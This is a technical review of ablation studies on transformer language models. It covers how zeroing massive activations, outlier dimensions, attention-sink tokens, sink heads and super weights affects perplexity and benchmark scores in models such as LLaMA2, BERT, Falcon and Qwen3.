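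Size doesn't predict the outcome either. Among the Gemma 3 models, the one with 4 billion parameters degrades badly, while those with 1 billion and 12 billion hardly change. The type of feed-forward block may be a better predictor. All six models that collapse have the gated design described earlier for Llama-style models, in which the block multiplies two terms. GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B and the two Falcon models lack it, and none of them collapses. Phi-4 also has the gated design but barely changes. Gating might therefore be necessary for collapse but not sufficient, although with so few models, many of them from the same families, the pattern could also be chance.

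Owen and colleagues zero massive activations only where they first appear, but in some models, such as Falcon-2-11B, later blocks add more. A small effect could therefore mean either that the model does not need massive activations or that the edit did not eliminate them. Measuring the largest activation in the layers after the edit would distinguish these explanations.

Phi-2's result is also weak evidence because the model's perplexity before ablation, 64.40, is more than twice that of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The test texts were probably too long for Phi-2. Owen and colleagues used 4,096 tokens for most models, but Microsoft trained Phi-2 on sequences of 2,048. An ablation that does no harm on such long texts may still harm the model on texts of 2,048 tokens or fewer.

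Of the 17 models, 14 also have massive activations without a BOS token, and each of them stays in the same group. The other three, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, have no massive activations to zero without the token. They also perform badly without it before any edit, with WikiText perplexities between 57 and 311 million.

### Hybrid models

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrids, models in which most layers use linear attention and the rest use ordinary attention, called full attention in this context. Linear attention needs less compute because it keeps a summary of the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. In these models, massive activations spike just before each full-attention layer rather than forming one long plateau. If full-attention layers are rare, the massive activations mostly fade between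 them.

Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero at the input of every full-attention layer, because a single early edit would miss the later spikes. Across six models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.63% to 29.43%. When they zeroed four random coordinates instead, which they tried in two of the models, performance stayed near normal.

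Perplexity on the WikiText-103 corpus rose from 11.63 to 20.10, an increase of about 0.55 in loss. By this measure, these models seem much less damaged than Falcon-7B after zeroing, but the damage was concentrated in tasks that require the model to retrieve a detail from the text. In the hardest version of a test where the detail is hidden in a long passage, accuracy fell from 36.93% to 4.27%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70.13% to 66.78%.

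Some of this contrast comes from the scoring. PIQA offers two answers, so guessing gives 50% and the score can fall only about 20 points before it reaches chance, whereas a retrieval score can drop to zero. But PIQA still lost only a sixth of its margin over guessing, while the retrieval test lost nearly nine-tenths of its score. A researcher who tried only these two tasks might wrongly conclude that the four coordinates are part of a retrieval mechanism. The usual control, deleting random coordinates, would not reveal this mistake because it harms neither task.

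When Su and colleagues replaced the spikes in two of the models with what they call a channel mean, retrieval accuracy also fell. This does not contradict the results for LLaMA2, because the channel mean suppressed the spikes, whereas the mean that Sun, Chen and colleagues used kept the massive activations at full size. "Mean ablation" can refer to very different interventions, depending on what researchers average over.

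Su and colleagues found the same spikes in 12 public hybrid models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. They tested deleting the spikes only in the six small models, so it is unknown whether the large ones depend on them as much.

### Zeroing a coordinate for every token

All the experiments above change a few cells of the hidden state, whereas zeroing an outlier dimension removes a whole column. The main results date from 2021 and 2022, and most concern BERT and its relatives, which are small by current standards and use post-norm. The researchers only set the coordinates to zero and did not try replacing them with their mean, so the results do not show whether the models need the information in these coordinates or just their usual size.

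Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm scale $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to zero at the end of every layer. This makes the coordinate zero for every token after every layer, and in a 12-layer model it changes 24 parameters per coordinate. They measured the loss on BERT's training task, masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. As a control, they disabled randomly chosen non-outlier coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

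| Model | Intact loss | Worst single outlier disabled | All outliers disabled (number) | Same number of random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 (2) | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 (2) | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 (2) | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 (3) | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 (3) | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 (2) | 2.00 |

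RoBERTa is affected most. Disabling one coordinate raises its loss from 1.99 to 5.23, a factor of 2.6, and its perplexity from about 7 to about 187. *BERT Busters* describes this as an increase in loss by almost a factor of four, but that figure matches the loss of 7.85 when both coordinates are disabled.

Random coordinates differ from outliers in size as well as position, so Kovaleva and colleagues added a control for size. In BERT-base, they disabled the 24 largest scaling factors in the whole model and their biases, the same number of parameters as for both outlier coordinates. The loss rose to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases and their scaling factors instead gave 3.42, still well below the 4.53 for the two outliers. Disabling large parameters therefore does more damage than disabling random ones, but the damage is greatest when the parameters belong to the same coordinate in layer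 after layer. Disabling the outliers only in the first layer or only in the last had little effect, and the loss grew as they were disabled in more layers.

The same method also degraded other models of the time. Disabling two coordinates raised the loss of ELECTRA from 4.8 to 8.1 and that of XLNet from 5.2 to 8.4. GPT-2 was the most robust. In its 770-million-parameter version, disabling one coordinate in the feed-forward outputs raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six increased perplexity more than 300-fold.

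### Before and after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled examples) and then disabled its outlier coordinates, 308 and 381. In a separate experiment, they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning. The table gives the changes in score, in points.

| Task | Intact | 308 disabled after | 381 disabled after | Both disabled after | Both disabled before |
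|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
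| RTE (inference) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Disabling random pairs of ordinary coordinates after fine-tuning changed the scores by about one point at most.

The first two rows show why locating a function by ablation requires caution. Coordinate 308 seems to matter for sentence similarity but hardly for grammar, and coordinate 381 shows the reverse pattern. Both are outliers whose removal also damages BERT's basic ability to predict words, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it would normally be that the two coordinates do different jobs.

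*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task instead of one. The crossed pattern kept the same direction, but its size depended heavily on the run. Without dimension 308, the average CoLA score fell by 9.6 points, compared with 2.2 in the single-run experiment. The STS-B score fell by 32 points, with a standard deviation of 17 between runs.

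In the SST-2 row, removing the two coordinates separately lowers the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points, but removing both lowers it by 20.8, presumably because each can partly make up for the loss of the other. Removing only one at a time would have missed most of the combined effect.

If the coordinates are removed before fine-tuning, the model mostly recovers. The losses in the last column range from 0.7 to 2.9 points and average about 1.5, although the paper's text gives 1.1. For STS-B, the loss from removing both coordinates falls from 44.1 points to 1.6.

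Disabling the coordinates after fine-tuning tests whether one particular set of trained weights relies on them, and it clearly does. But BERT can still learn the task if they are disabled before fine-tuning. A collapse under ablation is therefore evidence only that the trained weights rely on the coordinates, not that sentence similarity requires coordinate 308 or that a network without such a coordinate would do the task badly.

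Kovaleva and colleagues expected the recovery, because earlier work had shown that even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well from labelled examples. The model may therefore have learned new solutions during fine-tuning instead of repairing the old ones. Recovery on GLUE also doesn't show that the model regained its ability to predict masked words, or that pre-training would succeed without outlier dimensions.

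### The link to token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that the values at outlier coordinates 308 and 381 correlate far more strongly with how often a token occurs in BERT's pre-training data than the values at random coordinates do. Without these two coordinates, BERT fills in frequent words too often and rare ones too seldom. It also loses the pattern in which many tokens attend to the same few, often punctuation marks or the separator at the end of a sentence.

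Replacing these coordinates with a fixed mean would therefore probably be more harmful than doing the same to massive activations. A value that tracks token frequency differs from token to token, and the mean would erase those differences. Only a mean ablation on BERT itself could show whether the model depends on these differences.

The correlation for coordinate 381 is highest in the middle layers, and removing the coordinate does the most harm in layers 4 to 6. For coordinate 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers, but removal hurts word prediction most near the end of the network. So frequency alone does not explain where the damage occurs.

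Puccetti and colleagues tested whether frequency causes the outliers by training three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights but on differently prepared text. The scores are accuracies on MNLI.

| Training text | Intact | Most harmful outlier disabled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| A separator only every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
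| A separator after every sentence, half of the frequent words replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

Replacing frequent words with rare ones almost removed the effect, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the replacements turned much of the text into nonsense, and the resulting model was worse even before ablation. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the smaller drop.

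The copy with few separators fits the explanation less well. They count the separator's high frequency among the causes of the outliers, yet making the separator about ten times rarer left a coordinate whose removal did more harm. They suggest that this model relied more on its one damaging outlier because it had no second one. That is possible, but with only one training run per condition, this effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

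Their study counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if it has unusually large parameters and disabling it reduces accuracy on a test task at least five times as much as usual. This is a reasonable way to choose coordinates for further study, but it makes removing outlier dimensions harmful by definition, so the harm is not a finding.

The measured harm also depends on the test, and an easy test can make the coordinates look unimportant. Puccetti and colleagues disabled two outlier coordinates in a Vision Transformer, an image model. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9% when it had to choose among 100 kinds of object, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% when it had to choose among 10.

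### Outlier dimensions in larger models

Dettmers and colleagues ran the removal test on GPT-style models, in a study that covered sizes up to 13 billion parameters. They used the 6.0 rule to identify outlier dimensions by their activations and found at most seven per model. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

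They also measured the direct effect on attention by removing the outliers from the input of one layer at a time and passing the normal values on to the next, so that damage did not accumulate across layers. The largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, while removing random coordinates lowered it by 0.3% at most. The outlier dimensions therefore directly affect each layer's attention, and the rise in perplexity is not just a small error that grows from layer to layer.

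An increase of 600% to 1,000% makes perplexity 7 to 11 times as high and adds 1.9 to 2.4 units of loss. Falcon-7B's loss rises by a similar amount when its massive activations are removed, and LLaMA2-7B's rises far more when only four numbers are removed. Removing whole coordinates is a larger edit than either of these, but it isn't necessarily more harmful.

A model that tolerates the loss of one kind of outlier may not tolerate the loss of the other. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations did not affect GPT-2 or OPT-6.7B. Yet removing six coordinates was enough to disable the 770-million-parameter GPT-2, and the models that Dettmers and colleagues analysed included several from Meta, which also developed OPT. The models are not the same in every case, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is reason enough to test both kinds of outlier before describing a model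 as robust.

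## Removing the tokens that collect attention

Besides changing single values in the hidden state, researchers can stop later tokens from attending to a particular token. In some models, blocking attention to the first few tokens of a text does about as much damage as zeroing the massive activations.

### Evicting the first tokens

When a language model generates text, each layer stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text.

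Window attention limits the size of the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested it on LLaMA2-13B with a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache that held 1,024. The model worked normally until the text outgrew the cache and the first tokens dropped out, and then perplexity soared. They then tried a method they call StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens permanently and uses the other 1,020 places for the most recent tokens.

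| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First four tokens and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four tokens, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first figure is close to the 5,729 that the same model reached on WikiText when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed its two massive activations. Eviction also ruins question answering. On a continuous stream of ARC-Easy questions, LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered 3.58% correctly with window attention and 71.34% with StreamingLLM. It scored 71.25% when given the questions one at a time.

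Keeping the first four tokens restores the quality of the predictions, but it doesn't restore the model's access to the text between those tokens and the recent ones. Xiao and colleagues also found that numbering tokens by their position in the cache, instead of in the text, was crucial for performance, so replications should do the same.

A further test varied how many initial tokens stayed in the cache, using four models and 400,000 tokens of text from books. The cache held 4,096 tokens in total for LLaMA2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

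| Model | None kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

In this table, only LLaMA2-7B needs about four initial tokens, the number that Xiao and colleagues conclude models generally need. The other three models recover fully with one. Evicting the initial tokens adds 5.9 units of loss in LLaMA2-7B but only 0.6 in Pythia-12B and 0.4 in Falcon-7B, which both remain usable language models.

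### How eviction changes the attention weights

Suppose that the exponentiated scores in a head's softmax are 90 for the sink token and 1 for each of ten other tokens. Their sum, the denominator, is 100, so the sink gets 90% of the attention and each of the others gets 1%. Removing the sink from the cache reduces the sum to 10, so each remaining token's weight rises from 1% to 10% even though its score hasn't changed.

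Evicting the sink divides the remaining attention weights by $1-a$, where $a$ is the sink's share. The weights double if $a$ is 50% and grow a hundredfold if it is 99%. Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B might therefore degrade less because their heads give less attention to the first tokens, though the perplexities alone can't confirm this.

The effect on the head's output depends on the value vectors as well. One can write the output as

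$$o = a\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\,m$$

where $v_{\text{sink}}$ is the sink token's value vector and $m$ is the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their relative attention. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models with ordinary attention. The output is then about $(1-a)\,m$, and they describe the factor $1-a$ as an implicit gate that controls how strongly each head contributes.

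With $a = 0.9$, the head normally adds about $0.1\,m$ to the residual stream. After eviction it adds $m$, which has the same direction but is ten times as large. The output still carries the head's information about the remaining text, but it is far too large. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in most heads at once. Each layer also passes its distorted output to the next, which changes the later queries and keys.

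MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* also attributes the collapse to the missing part of the softmax denominator. It notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned term to the denominator, which remains no matter which tokens are evicted from the cache. Eviction may still do harm in such models, since *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token stayed a sink in several heads of a model with such a term.

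### Position and content

Xiao and colleagues replaced the first tokens with line breaks to test whether the model depends on the meaning of those tokens or only on having some tokens in those positions. Perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, so they concluded that position matters more than meaning. LLaMA2-13B suits this control because, unlike LLaMA2-7B, it does not develop massive activations on line breaks in the middle of a text.

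Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers also ran the model without a cache, reprocessing the most recent tokens for every prediction. This method is slow, but even without the original first tokens, its perplexity is almost the same as StreamingLLM's. The model processes the oldest token in the window as the first token of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly any token develops massive activations in that position, so the oldest token can presumably serve as a new sink. With window attention, however, the oldest remaining token still has the key that the model computed for it in the middle of the text.

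A token's identity can also matter. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the BOS token with the 16th token of each text. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink rate at the first position fell only from 93.2% to 91.8%, even though an ordinary token now occupied it. The BOS token also became a sink at position 16. Either the first position or the BOS token is therefore enough to produce a sink in this model.

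In GPT-2, the attention sink seems to depend almost entirely on position. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so researchers can remove one and keep the other. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that zeroing the BOS token's own vector left 99.7% of the attention to the first position in place, while removing all the position vectors greatly weakened the sink.

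Xiao and colleagues also trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. They then measured perplexity with different numbers of initial tokens in the cache.

| Model | None kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Dedicated sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

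A model with the dedicated token needs only one initial token. Xiao and colleagues had suspected that LLaMA2 needs several because most of its training sequences began with a more or less random token, and this result fits that explanation. However, the ordinary small model is only slightly worse with one initial token than with four, so it barely has the problem that the dedicated token is meant to solve.

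The difference between the models is much larger in the first column, where losing all initial tokens raises the ordinary model's perplexity by about half but disables the model with the dedicated token. Training with a fixed sink made this model depend far more on a single token. The experiment can't separate the effect of that token's position from the effect of its content, because the dedicated token was always the same and always came first.

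### Four ways to "remove" a sink

In ablation studies, "removing an attention sink" can mean evicting the token, masking attention to it, zeroing its value vector or changing its hidden state. The formula for a head's output shows that these interventions have different effects. The last column of the table assumes that the sink gets 90% of the attention and has a value vector near zero. The table also includes removal of the whole head for comparison.

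| Intervention | Output of the head | Size compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Evicting the token, or masking it before the softmax | $m$ | 10 times |
| Zeroing its value vector, or its attention weight after the softmax | $(1-a)\,m$ | About the same |
| Changing its hidden state | Depends on the new key and value | Anything from near zero to 10 times or more |
| Removing the head | 0 | Zero |

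**Masking** the sink before the softmax has the same immediate effect on a head as eviction, because the remaining weights again increase so that they sum to 1. Setting the sink's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, which gives the same result as zeroing its value vector. If a paper mentions only "masking", readers can't tell which of these two ablations it used.

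Ablations can also differ in when they remove the first tokens. StreamingLLM's baseline evicts them only when the cache is full, so the model has already processed many tokens that could attend to the sink. A mask applied from the start affects every token except the first, which must be exempt because it has no other token to attend to.

Masks can also be partial. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, adds $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, which multiplies its weight by $\eta$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With $\eta = 0.5$, a sink that received 90% of the attention still receives 82%, because its halved weight of 0.45 is rescaled together with the 0.10 that the other tokens share. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) typically subtracts 10 from the score, which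 would reduce the same sink to about 0.04%.

A model may form new sinks even when all the existing ones are masked. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, other tokens developed massive activations when researchers masked the existing sinks one after another. If the same happened in a language model, the ablation would understate the effect of removing sinks, so it is worth measuring where the attention goes after masking.

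**Zeroing the value vector** in a layer leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged. Fu and colleagues tried it on two Qwen3 models, first in all heads and then only in heads that put more than 75% of their attention on the first token. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | First token's value zeroed | Average | MMLU |
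|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Nowhere | 70.36 | 75.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | In high-sink heads | 70.38 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | In all heads | 64.10 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nowhere | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | In high-sink heads | 67.09 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | In all heads | 65.90 | 74.67 |

Zeroing the first token's value vector in the high-sink heads does no measurable harm. Fu and colleagues also call the drop from zeroing it in all heads "negligible", but on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, lost half of its margin over guessing. The vector therefore does matter in some heads, apparently those that attend less to the first token. The edit was also fairly mild, because Fu and colleagues made it after the model had filled its cache, when the stored tokens had already used the original value.

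Even a small value vector can affect a head's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that the sink's value vector acts as a bias that the head adds to every token's output. Zeroing the vector removes this bias, whereas mean ablation would keep it.

**Changing the hidden state** can alter both the key and the value in every later layer, so the outcome depends on where and how the state is changed. For example, zeroing the massive activations after the second layer of LLaMA2-7B is catastrophic. Zeroing the BOS token embedding at the input of GPT-2 leaves the sink almost intact because the position embedding remains.

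Deleting the BOS token from the prompt differs from all four interventions because the next token moves into the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, that token becomes the sink and the model still works well, but some Gemma models perform poorly without BOS. Even if a model works well without BOS in its prompt, it may collapse when the first token is evicted from its cache.

These results come from different models and tests, so they cannot be used to rank the interventions by how much they harm any one model. *BOS Summary* (2026) similarly separates methods that steer a model by changing how much attention its sink receives from those that change what the sink carries.

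### Removing the heads that attend to the sink

Many of the heads that attend most to the sink token are not important, even though the token itself is. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed a head with very high attention to the first token, but it sometimes fell when they removed a head with low attention to that token.

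They then removed many heads at once, starting with those that attended most to the first token and leaving the first and last layers intact. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that require a written solution, and its scores are for removing 12.5% of the heads in every model.

| Model | Heads removed | Multiple choice | WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K, 12.5% removed |
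|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.71 → 20.55 | 49.1% → 44.5% |

Removing these heads barely changes scores on multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3-4B loses nearly two-thirds of its GSM8K score. Removing one such head has little effect on performance, while removing an eighth of all heads can reduce it substantially. In the deeper layers, heads with high attention to the first token could reliably be removed with little harm, but in Llama-3.1-8B some early layers with high sink scores were more sensitive to removal.

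Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures for identifying inactive heads, based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs, in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a measure marked as inactive and recorded how many they could zero while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

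Selecting heads by their attention to the first token allowed an average of 4.6% of heads to be zeroed, compared with 12.2% when using the best other measure for each model. The most reliable measure was the average size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. Fu and colleagues cite this study and one by Sok and colleagues for the claim that models can do without over 25% of their heads, but the highest share for any model in this study is 20.6%.

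Attention to the first token was an especially poor guide to which heads were safe to zero in OLMo-2-7B. It identified only 0.4% of heads, compared with 8.3% for output size. Strong sinks seem to be rare in this family. On MMLU, 85% of the heads in the instruction-tuned version put less than 8% of their attention on the first token.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads anew for each input, so their 12.2% is not a fixed set that one could delete permanently. They also describe earlier work by Guo and colleagues on LLaMA2-7B, in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, so a head that does nothing on one kind of text can be active on another.

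### Why the token can matter more than the heads

Removing a head and evicting its sink token change the head's output in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the normal output is about $0.1\,m$. Removing the head reduces this to zero, a change of $0.1\,m$. Evicting the token raises it to $m$, a change of $0.9\,m$, which is nine times as large. As a head gives more of its attention to the sink, removing the head changes the output less and evicting the sink changes it more. For a head that gives the sink 99% of its attention, eviction causes a change 99 times as large as removal does.

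Eviction also affects every head that uses the sink, whereas the pruning experiments remove at most about a quarter of the heads. Most heads that count as having a sink are not close to inactive. A head that just passes the 0.3 threshold of Gu and colleagues still gives 70% of its attention to other tokens, so removing the head can deprive the model of useful information.

One could test this explanation by setting the outputs of a model's strongest sink heads to zero before evicting its first tokens. Those outputs could not then grow tenfold, so eviction should add less damage than it does in the intact model.

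## Deleting the weights and neurons that produce the outliers

Activations exist only while a model runs, but the weights that produce them are stored, so a researcher can delete those weights permanently. The edit can be even smaller than those described so far. In Mistral-7B, setting one of the roughly seven billion weights to zero reduces the model to guessing.

### How a feed-forward block writes a massive activation

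The feed-forward block of a Llama-style model consists of many parallel units (11,008 in LLaMA2-7B). Each unit has one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. It takes the dot product of the normalised token vector $h$ with its gate row and with its up row, applies SiLU to the first result, and multiplies the output by the second. The weights in its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ set how much of this product the unit adds to each coordinate of the residual stream.

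Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on 1,024 sentences and compared the vectors before and after SiLU in the step-up block. For the tokens that receive massive activations, SiLU barely changed the vectors' length or direction, so each unit approximately multiplies two linear functions of $h$.

Suppose a unit's gate row and up row point in nearly the same direction, and both give 20 for some token. The product is 400, and a weight of 5 in $W_{\text{down}}$ turns it into 2,000. If both rows give 10 for another token, the result is only 500, and if both give 0.5, it is about 1.

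To get the general formula, write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the two rows of unit $i$, and $w_{ki}$ for the weight that connects the unit to coordinate $k$. Adding up all the units gives

$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k\, h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, and its value depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $S_k$ is far larger than all the others. Other coordinates have no such eigenvalue. If $s$ is the unit eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, then

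$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, once the learned gain has become part of the weight matrices. (The preprint prints this step without the squares, although the line above it has them.)

If $d = 4{,}096$ and $\lambda = 1$, a value chosen for illustration, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.8 receives a value of 2,621, about as large as the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B. A vector in a random direction would receive about 1 on average, because its $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096.

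Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such a block a directional quadratic amplifier. They found that the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and in fixed proportions, equal to the ratios of their eigenvalues. The signs are constant because a square is never negative, so a massive activation always has the sign of its $\lambda$.

The first token's vector lines up with $s$ because the token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns the vector towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their vectors turn towards $s$ in much the same way. The few tokens that do not trigger massive activations in first position have embeddings close to their random starting values, probably because training rarely updated them.

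This account offers a way to find outlier coordinates without running the model. The Frobenius norm of $U_k$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is exceptionally large for the affected coordinates, and only in step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B it singles out the same three coordinates that carry the massive activations. Building a separate $d \times d$ matrix for every coordinate is unnecessary, because

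$$\lVert U_k \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ki}\, w_{kj}\,(g_i \cdot g_j)(u_i \cdot u_j)$$

requires only the products between rows, after multiplying the RMSNorm gain into them.

An ablation can interrupt this process at three points, and researchers have given each a name of its own.

| Set to zero | What the block no longer writes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ | One unit's contribution to one coordinate | Super weight |
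| One unit's rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ | Everything from that unit | Massive weights |
| One output of $W_{\text{down}}$ | Everything the block adds to one coordinate | Critical neuron |

### Super weights

Yu and colleagues introduced the term super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They ran a model once, looked for spikes in the activations around $W_{\text{down}}$, and traced each spike to an unusually large weight. Removing such a weight raised perplexity by orders of magnitude.

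In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested the claim on ten models. In five, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In the other five, they zeroed the two weights with the largest magnitude in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

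| Model | Weights zeroed | Chosen by | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Activation spikes | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Activation spikes | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Activation spikes | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Activation spikes | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Activation spikes | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
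| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Magnitude | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Magnitude | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Magnitude | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Magnitude | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Magnitude | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The replication reproduced the original result in all five models where it used the original coordinates. OLMo-7B still answers most ARC-Easy questions correctly despite a perplexity of 42,024. The test only requires ranking a few given answers, which a model may still do fairly well even if it can no longer write a sentence.

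The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. The abstract concludes that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". But the two halves differ both in the models and in the way of choosing weights, so a model without super weights and a search that missed them would look the same. (The paper's methods section even describes the OLMo weights as chosen by magnitude, while its table and its list of limitations attribute them to Yu and colleagues.)

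Other studies suggest that the search missed important weights in at least some of these models. Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and both models collapsed. The blocks that produce those activations must therefore contain important weights, even if no single weight is important on its own. The lack of an effect in Gemma-2-9B is easier to believe, because even zeroing its massive activations did little harm.

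The quadratic form explains why a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to its effect. A weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ adds its value times its unit's product to the residual stream. In the earlier example, a weight of 5 added 2,000 because the product was 400. In a unit whose product never exceeds 0.1, the same weight would add at most 0.5. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, although they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues therefore conclude that high magnitude is not enough to identify a super weight.

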